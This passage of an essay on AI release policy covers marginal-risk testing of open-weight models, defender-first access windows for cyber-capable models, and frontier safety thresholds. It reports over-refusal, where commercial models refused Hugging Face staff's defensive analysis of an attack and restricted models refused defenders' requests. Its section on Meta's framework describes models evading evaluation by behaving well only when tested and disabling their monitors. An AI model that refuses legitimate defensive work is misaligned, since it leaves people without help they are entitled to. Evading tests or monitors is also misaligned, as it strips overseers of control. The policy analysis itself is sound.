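OpenAI used a more demanding way to estimate marginal risk before it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in hacking competitions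 where the goal is to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests designed around two questions, one of which was whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model fell short of High in every case, even after training with OpenAI's own advanced methods. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

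The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, OpenAI found another open model that scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add slightly to open models' biological capabilities without substantially advancing the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

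Only the comparison with other open models measures marginal risk. The comparison with High would have given the same answer without any other open models, which makes the decision easier to defend. The comparison with o3 also supports the decision, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss added little risk. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's servers, with safeguards in place, while anyone could retrain gpt-oss on their own hardware.

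This was a great improvement on the judgement about GPT-2, which began with staff trying out the model and worrying about what they saw. But it was still a company's test of its own product, in a few areas. In some of the biology tests, gpt-oss was ahead, and an attacker with methods that nobody had in 2025 might later get more out of the same weights.

### What later open models have changed

The gpt-oss comparison quickly became outdated. Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for open models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match those of the best models, open or hosted. If such a model is well ahead of other open models, its developer can't argue that people could download an equivalent, and has to compare it with hosted models instead.

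They recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model's capabilities compare with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier should get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring, while one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change, such as new training methods or the ability to use tools. They cite research that found removing safeguards makes a larger difference to dangerous capabilities as models grow, so a reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about a much larger model.

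At least one open developer has become more cautious. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks, which arise when the same abilities serve both good and harmful purposes. GPT-2 was also released in stages, but GLM-5.3's early users were security partners evaluating the finished model. But Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools, two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint.

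### The drifting baseline

The main objection to counting only added risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than one unit of risk to what is already available. Ten releases in a row each add exactly one unit. All of them pass, and together they have added ten units, which nobody would have approved as a single step. If Rₙ is the total risk after release *n*, the separate additions sum to the whole change:

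(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

The test limits the risk each release adds, but not the total added over a series of releases. Imprecise evaluations can also hide that total. If an evaluation can't detect differences smaller than two units, and each of ten releases adds less than that, every release will look like no change, even though comparing the first model with the last would clearly show one. The finding that gpt-oss "may marginally increase" biological capabilities is an example of an increase that is easy to accept once but harder to accept ten times.

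In 2019, the Grover team said that releasing its largest model would do little harm because other large models were already public. OpenAI's release decision two months later partly followed the same reasoning. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other's is coming, even though the two releases together add all of the risk.

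Defenders of the marginal view can reply that the example leaves out the benefits. If each release also brought three units of benefit, the ten together would bring thirty units of benefit and ten of harm, which may be an acceptable trade-off. This reply works for someone who weighs added benefits against added harms, but not for a developer that skips the weighing because it treats any small added harm as negligible.

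They can also point out that defences improve between releases. Suppose people remove a fifth of the accumulated risk before each new release adds its unit. The total after ten releases is then about 4.5 units instead of 10, and it never exceeds 5. If releases come so fast that people can remove only a tenth each time, the total reaches about 6.5 after ten and approaches 10 in the long run. The total therefore depends on how quickly releases come as well as how much risk each one adds. Better defences also don't help against a catastrophe that happens before anyone has built them.

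A more direct remedy is to fix the reference date. Every developer would compare its model with what was available on, say, 1 January 2024, and could add no more than three units to the risk on that date. In the example, the fourth release would fail. This exposes the drift but doesn't undo it. If rivals have already added ten units, a cautious developer that withholds an equivalent model still prevents almost nothing and deprives its users of the benefits. A fixed date works better for judging whether the whole industry has gone too far than for judging the latest release.

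A cap on total risk has a similar problem. Someone has to decide which developer may use up the last of the allowed risk, and a first-come, first-served rule gives developers a reason to hurry. No company can enforce such a cap alone, and some companies' policies let them relax their safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model without similar safeguards.

Tse and colleagues recommend two measures that a single developer could adopt together: suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable, and periodically reviewing whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss were roughly similar, since the High capability threshold does not change when a competitor publishes something. But a fixed line stops the accepted level of risk from drifting upward only for the dangers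 it covers, and only if the developer keeps the line when a rival crosses it.

### Who can use the substitute, and how easily

Even a correct baseline can mislead if it describes what is possible for an expert. Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a certain attack. Existing tools are good enough for the 50 who have the training, and a new model would make the attack possible for 400. An evaluator who asks whether the attack was already possible will answer yes and may conclude that the model adds nothing. In fact it adds 350 potential attackers. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore compare the old and new chances of success separately for each group:

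added harm = Σ (people in the group) × (new chance − old chance) × (harm per success)

Tse and colleagues divide users of open models into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams who can rebuild its safeguards and surrounding software, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An estimate of the risk added by ordinary users should include their use of models that professional teams have modified and republished. The distinction also matters when a developer restricts access, because a restriction may delay novices much longer than experts.

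A release can matter even if it gives nobody a new ability, because making something easier can change how often people do it. An early essay on GPT-2, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company's caution on the ground that fake media had never been so easy to make, even though Photoshop had long existed. If a personalized scam message takes a dollar's worth of work and earns 50 cents on average, few criminals will write one. If a model can write it for a cent, they may send millions, using only public information.

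Whether this extra volume does harm depends on the defences. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so the number of victims need not rise in proportion to the number of attempts. Volume is more dangerous where people have to examine each case. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate them. Honest users also get much of their benefit from convenience, since they too could often have done the work by hand. A developer that counts the time its model saves programmers as a benefit should therefore count the time it saves criminals as a harm.

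## The case for giving defenders access first

The same AI model can help criminals break into a hospital's computers and help software companies fix the flaws those criminals would use. Some people conclude that, for abilities like this, who gets access first matters more than whether the model is released. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can use it while defenders are still writing and testing repairs. If nobody gets it, the flaws will still be there when a rival or a thief has a similar model. Supporters of this view would therefore start with a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use the model before the public can.

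### The precedent in software security

Security researchers have long handled individual software flaws this way. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers and keeps it from the public while they write a patch for users to install. By convention, the finder publishes the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch comes out if the maintainers finish early.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory behind such deadlines to a 2008 model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu. In that model, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. The arrangement works if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and if most users install the patch before attackers work out what it repairs.

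AI weakens all three conditions. Many people can now use models to find the same flaw independently and cheaply. Attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit, or working method of attack, in hours instead of days or weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore propose giving defenders early access to the model that finds the flaws, as well as early notice of each flaw. The AI developer would decide how long defenders have the model before others get it.

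### Whom withholding delays

A restriction gives defenders a head start only if it delays attackers more. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled this with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and often lack the adversaries' ways of getting hold of a model. The developer chooses one of four policies:

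- controlled access, through hosting or some other gate, with no planned end
- a defender-first window, after which the developer publishes the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions

Under controlled access, each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute. With a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The expected time that a group spends with access, counting later years for less, is

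A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

where ρ is the discount rate. A group with a higher λ always has a higher A. Restriction therefore favours adversaries in access time exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, whereas immediate release would give each group 2.86.

The same assumptions show how much a release would add by a given date. After one year at the baseline rates, 39 percent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would help more of the defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the result reverses. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and a model equally useful to both, a release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries.

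None of this proves that release is better whenever adversaries are faster. When access is restricted, opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute for the model, so they gain nearly its full capability from a release. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's result covers who gets access and when, but the harm also depends on how people use that access.

### When a window is useful

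Selected defenders gain nothing from early access until they have put some protection in place. For an exclusive head start, they must do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, which means that defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 percent of the time.

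Extending that window would be almost useless, because defenders would succeed only about 11 percent of the time even if it never closed. If they worked twice as fast, their chance would rise to about 20 percent. A developer in this position should spend its money on helping defenders write and install patches.

Giving defenders a longer head start does more good when adversaries are slower. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders need less than five months on average. Their chance of success is about 42 percent with a three-month head start and 60 percent with six months, but it can't exceed 72 percent however long the developer waits. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Commey's formula describes one representative deployment and ignores faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders.

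### How the four policies rank

Commey's full comparison adds the benefits of wider access, opportunistic misuse, the value of having many independent defenders, and a one-time loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and higher numbers are better:

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of test points where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% |
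| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The test points are 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The defender-first window comes out slightly ahead at the baseline, but open weights with safeguards come out ahead more often across the other combinations. Safeguards help because they deter some casual misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

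Commey chose the inputs as illustrations and did not estimate them from data, so the shares aren't probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was the best policy at 32.3 percent of the points with wider input ranges, but at only 7.7 percent with narrower ones. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but the model allowed at most two years, so that figure shouldn't be read as a recommendation either.

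The ranking depends more on opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access than on how fast adversaries are. Controlled access ranks first at 2.5 percent of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the benefits of wider access grow, but only from 25.3 to 12.9 percent between the slowest and fastest adversaries. Two people who agree about how quickly a foreign intelligence service could obtain a model may therefore still disagree about releasing it if they differ on opportunistic misuse or the benefits.

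### A race between patches and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* models what happens after the developer has chosen a window. The developer moves first and can release the new model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The attacker then tries to exploit one or more software flaws while the defender tries to fix them, and each takes one action a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can also build an exploit by studying a patch after it ships.

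Each step before shipping has a chance of success every week, which depends on the AI model the player has. A step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks on average. The rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor in their study, Claude Mythos Preview, imply these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
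|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, the defender works faster but falls further behind. The defender comes out ahead only when the attacker still has the older model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' capabilities protects defenders, rather than the level they share. When they moved both sides from GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed.

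For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the laboratory's best choice was a 24-week window of early access for defenders. This lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under a public release. With one flaw, the best window was typically 12 weeks. These lengths depend on the cost of delaying the release, for which Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value because they had no public data.

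The capability rates are also weak evidence, because nobody measured how often these models complete each step in a week. Instead, Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and to estimate the rates from test results. They varied the rates according to how much the five personas disagreed, and a defender-first window remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the trials. But five personas of one language model can share the same mistake, and this check would not reveal it.

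More importantly for the policy, attackers in this game can't get the new capability until the laboratory gives them access. They can't steal it or use an equally good model from a rival. The game therefore explains why a head start is valuable to defenders, but it assumes that the laboratory can provide one. Commey's model allows for other sources of the capability, and the head start disappears when adversaries have them.

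### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give a group of organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and did not plan to make the model generally available. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It found another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

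Anthropic gave two main reasons for the restriction. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps including some who would not deploy them safely, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and planned to test new ones on a less risky model first. Nolan (2026) reported that the company worried the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

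The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

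These numbers show that the partners used the window, and the Firefox repairs are what its supporters hoped for. But the numbers don't show how much harm the window prevented. Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it, and nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. Some of the gain was available without Mythos Preview. Customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already on general release.

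In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It was working towards a general release of models at this level but knew of no developer with strong enough safeguards.

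Access to later models widened unevenly. The US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. On 6 October the company opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, and the original partners moved to the level called Specialized Access. Six months after the first announcement, many more defenders could apply for a model of this kind with fewer restrictions, though they still had to qualify.

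### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has mostly restricted particular abilities rather than whole models. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), it said it wanted trusted defenders to have advanced AI before attackers used it at scale. Its Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red also supports simulated attacks, which testers use to find out what a real attacker could do.

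The access levels differ greatly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests in which a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as bypassing a login. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5 percent, and the version for Daybreak Blue, the lower level for approved defenders, answered 2 percent. Defenders at that level therefore got almost no more help with these requests than the public did.

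OpenAI took a similar approach when it released its Astra model in September. Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI released it broadly while making some of its cybersecurity abilities less accessible than others. The broadly released version could still do defensive work.

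GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and that other customers at that level would get access over the next few weeks. OpenAI also let more Daybreak Blue organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defence. A comparable Google programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

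OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use these exploits to take complete control of it. The owners of the software had patched all the reported flaws, according to a CyberScoop report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each Linux flaw if that was the whole expense. Many criminal groups could afford to look for a few flaws at that price, which is a reason both to restrict the model and to fix the flaws quickly.

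Restricting a model's dangerous abilities deprives the public of less than withholding the whole model. OpenAI limited Astra's most dangerous cyber features to a few users, while others could still write, program and do research with it. Because the public loses less, the developer can justify a longer delay. But this approach depends on the public version's refusals. If attackers can get around them, they get the restricted abilities on the first day. A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards should therefore withhold the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, even though honest users lose more.

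Vetting also can't prevent harm from an approved customer's mistakes or a stolen account. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI added continuous monitoring and limited high-risk tools to approved network addresses. In one test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its assigned targets 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor. The newer model's rate still means about seven violations in 10,000 trials, which could matter in a programme with thousands of users.

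### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given Mythos Preview to roughly 200. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers are unlikely to be among the first to get access.

Supporters can answer that a few recipients can protect many others. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos Preview. This argument is strong when the software is widely used, but such updates don't fix flaws in software that a water company wrote itself, or a network that a school has set up badly.

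Some researchers inside the programmes also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Hugging Face had a similar problem after the July 2026 break-in. Commey recounts that its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, and the models refused because the commands looked like an attack. The staff finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running an open model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines, so they also didn't have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

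The incident shows that a defender can have an account with a leading developer and still lack the help it needs during an attack, though one case doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. Commey suggests that providers offer identified emergency teams a less restricted mode, with close logging and a later review, or that critical organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines. Either would help such a defender more than getting access a few months earlier to a model that refuses its requests.

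### Who chooses the defenders

Giving access only to selected defenders also gives power to whoever selects them. A bank that gets the model early can repair its systems while its competitors can't, and a security company can sell services that others can't match. Commey points out that controlled access also protects the developer's subscription income and keeps customers dependent on it, whether or not the restriction improves security. A developer that benefits in this way may keep access restricted for longer than is good for everyone else. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security products as an important way to increase its sales to businesses.

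Commercial motives can also lead a company to release too much. It may publish a model's weights to undercut a competitor or make the model an industry standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

Governments can also influence access, as the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows. A defender who relies on a hosted model can lose it suddenly if the developer or a government, possibly a foreign one, cuts off access. Some of these problems would be smaller if an outside body chose recipients by published criteria. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such projects, but in 2026 developers still ran their own programmes.

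### Slow patches

Early access for defenders protects people only if someone fixes the flaws they find, and in the first months of Project Glasswing, patching lagged far behind discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities.

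Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day period still lay ahead and that it had probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down. Based on the findings that experts had checked, Anthropic estimated that its search had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code. Even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in the six and a half weeks after the launch, repairing 3,900 at that pace would take more than six years, while Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within one year.

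A patch can also help attackers before all users have installed it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, attackers build up to 54 percent of their exploits from published patches when there are two flaws and users install updates slowly. Finding more flaws can therefore make users less safe for a while if nobody helps them update.

These delays are a good reason not to expect early access to work by itself. But giving attackers the model at the same time would leave even less time for repairs. The better response is to put resources into the slow steps. OpenAI's researchers prepared patches for the Linux flaws along with the reports, which spares maintainers some of the work. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

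Commey recommends tying a window to results rather than a date, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they cover. But a developer can't wait indefinitely for those results. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. After roughly that long, attackers may be able to download a similar model, even if defenders haven't finished their work. The estimate is only a guide, because a state agency might steal a model sooner.

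### Whether the approach carries over to biology

Anthropic expects future models to help both attackers and defenders in many fields besides cybersecurity, and thinks it has learned a lot from Project Glasswing about how to respond. Biology is the hardest field in which to apply those lessons. A software company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but vaccine makers have to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver each dose, and some people will refuse it. Defenders also may not know which disease to prepare for, whereas they can examine a program like Firefox for flaws.

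In the formula, μ is much lower. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders need two years on average to prepare for a new biological threat and adversaries need one year on average to find a substitute for the model. Defenders would then finish first within a one-year window about 26 percent of the time, and even with an unlimited window they would finish first only a third of the time. A developer that gives the model to a thousand biologists would risk a leak from each of them in return for a head start that most could not use in time.

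Some biological defences, like software patches, can be deployed quickly. Companies that make DNA to order could use early access to improve how they screen orders for dangerous sequences. Better ventilation would protect people against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, but it would take years to install widely. Giving a few recipients a short period of early access could therefore make sense for DNA screening, but for vaccines or ventilation the developer would have to withhold the model for years or find another way to make it safe.

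## The case for limits that benefits cannot outweigh

Some people think a developer should stop weighing benefits against harms for the largest dangers, such as a model that could help someone start an epidemic. In their view, these outcomes are so bad that the developer may run only a very small risk of them, however much users would gain, and must show that the risk is that small before going ahead. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer has to wait, whereas under the break-even rule it would use its best guess.

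In late 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They named no benefit that would make losing control worthwhile.

### Ruin, consent and weak estimates

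Nobody can make up for a ruinous loss with later gains. Suppose each new model brings 10 units of benefit and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does 500 units of harm and ends everything. Each release passes a test of expected net benefit, because the benefit of 10 units exceeds the expected harm of 5. But the chance of avoiding the catastrophe through *n* releases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half after 69 releases and to 37 percent after 100.

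A defender of expected net benefit can correctly reply that 500 units is too low. If the catastrophe would also end all later releases, the loss should include their benefits. It might then exceed 1,000 units, and the release would fail the test. But the developer would have to put a number on everything people could lose, which a limit on the probability of catastrophe doesn't require.

Most of the people a catastrophe would kill have never agreed to the risk. Medical researchers may not enrol people in a dangerous trial without their consent, even if the trial would save more lives than it took. Supporters of limits think AI developers should follow the same principle. People who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the delay either, so consent is a strong reason for a limit only if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who believes it is worse can accept that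 people will die because of the delay and still refuse to release a system.

The argument from weak estimates doesn't depend on that question. When a release decision depends on a tiny probability that no test can measure precisely, a company that profits from the release has a motive to believe the lowest plausible estimate. A rule against releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen is harder to bend, because testers can check much of what the model can do. Someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous, but they can do so before any product is waiting for approval.

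### From a threat scenario to a decision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the documents in which twelve companies explained, after a 2024 summit in Seoul, how they manage catastrophic risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its 2025 document, describes the procedure step by step.

Meta begins with outcomes it wants to prevent and works out how someone could cause them. In one threat scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so at much lower cost. Meta then identifies the abilities the model would need, such as reliably exploiting flaws in large, complex programs, and tests for them. To estimate how dangerous the system could be at its worst, Meta usually tests the model before adding safeguards and gives it the tools it would have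 in use.

Two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to at least one.
- **Critical:** continued development could already do so, or release would make a scenario possible that would not be possible otherwise, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the setting it plans.

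A high-risk model needs tighter security and tested safeguards before release. If the risk is critical, Meta must also reduce it before continuing development. Staff then repeat the threat analysis with the safeguards in place to judge the remaining risk. One of the two officials approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Meta may release the model only if the safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate.

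Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not permanently bar a model's release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity meant that, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. The limit applied to the risk that remained after those safeguards, so the soundness of the decision depended on how well OpenAI had judged them.

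Meta counts an outcome as new if people could not achieve it with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. This baseline avoids the drift that comes from comparing each model with a rival's latest one.

Version 2 also adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. The outcome Meta aims to prevent is losing the ability either to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation. A model could defeat evaluation by behaving well only when it detects a test, and could defeat monitoring by disabling its monitors. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. It assumes that catastrophic harm eventually would, so it doesn't need to estimate the damage before applying the limit.

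### Where benefits still enter

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two similar levels. The company doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The deployment rule makes no exception for very useful models, but "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, and the executives who make that judgement know what the company would lose by delaying a release.

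Meta lists a model's expected benefits at the planning stage. For moderate-risk models, it may also consider factors beyond catastrophic risk when it decides whether to release. Meta promises to protect the weights of critical-risk models against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but the corresponding rule for high-risk models has no such qualification. Read literally, these rules let the company consider expense when protecting its most dangerous models but not when protecting less dangerous ones.

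In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant "critical capability level", and that it would extend this review to large internal deployments of models able to do advanced AI research. When it introduced the framework in 2024, it said that its plans for reducing risk should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. Benefits can therefore influence how strong the safeguards are, even if they don't justify deploying a model without adequate ones.

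Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

### An upper limit, a lower limit and weighing in between

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared a model that OpenAI had withheld to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he said nobody would debate whether a manufacturer should sell such a car. The comparison is persuasive for brakes that fail often, but no brake is perfect, and manufacturers do sell cars whose brakes will fail once in a very large number of journeys. A practical limit therefore has to specify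 how much risk is too much.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says it normally regards a risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. That means paying for a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that deliberately favours safety.

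Suppose a factory exposes 100,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of death, so two of them are expected to die each year. A safeguard costing £4 million a year would prevent one of those deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits rejects the safeguard. If the regulator treats only costs above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the factory has to pay for it. At a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, the factory would be above the upper limit, and its owner would have to reduce the risk or stop, however profitable the factory was.

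Limits on each person's risk are not enough for a technology that could kill many people at once. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would just meet HSE's limit for each member of the public, but in a population of 8 billion it would cause about 800,000 expected deaths a year. For large accidents, HSE separately proposes that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster on that scale would be 50 times that limit.

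Khlaaf and colleagues' hazard ratings for Codex also had a level at which work must stop, a level at which it can go ahead, and a middle range in which managers decide. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive can draw on long records of industrial accidents, while AI developers have almost no data on catastrophes.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of setting limits. A risk threshold directly limits how much risk is acceptable, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without further protection. Risk thresholds are more principled, because an ability matters only for what it might lead to, but evaluators can't yet measure the risk reliably. The paper therefore recommends that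 companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

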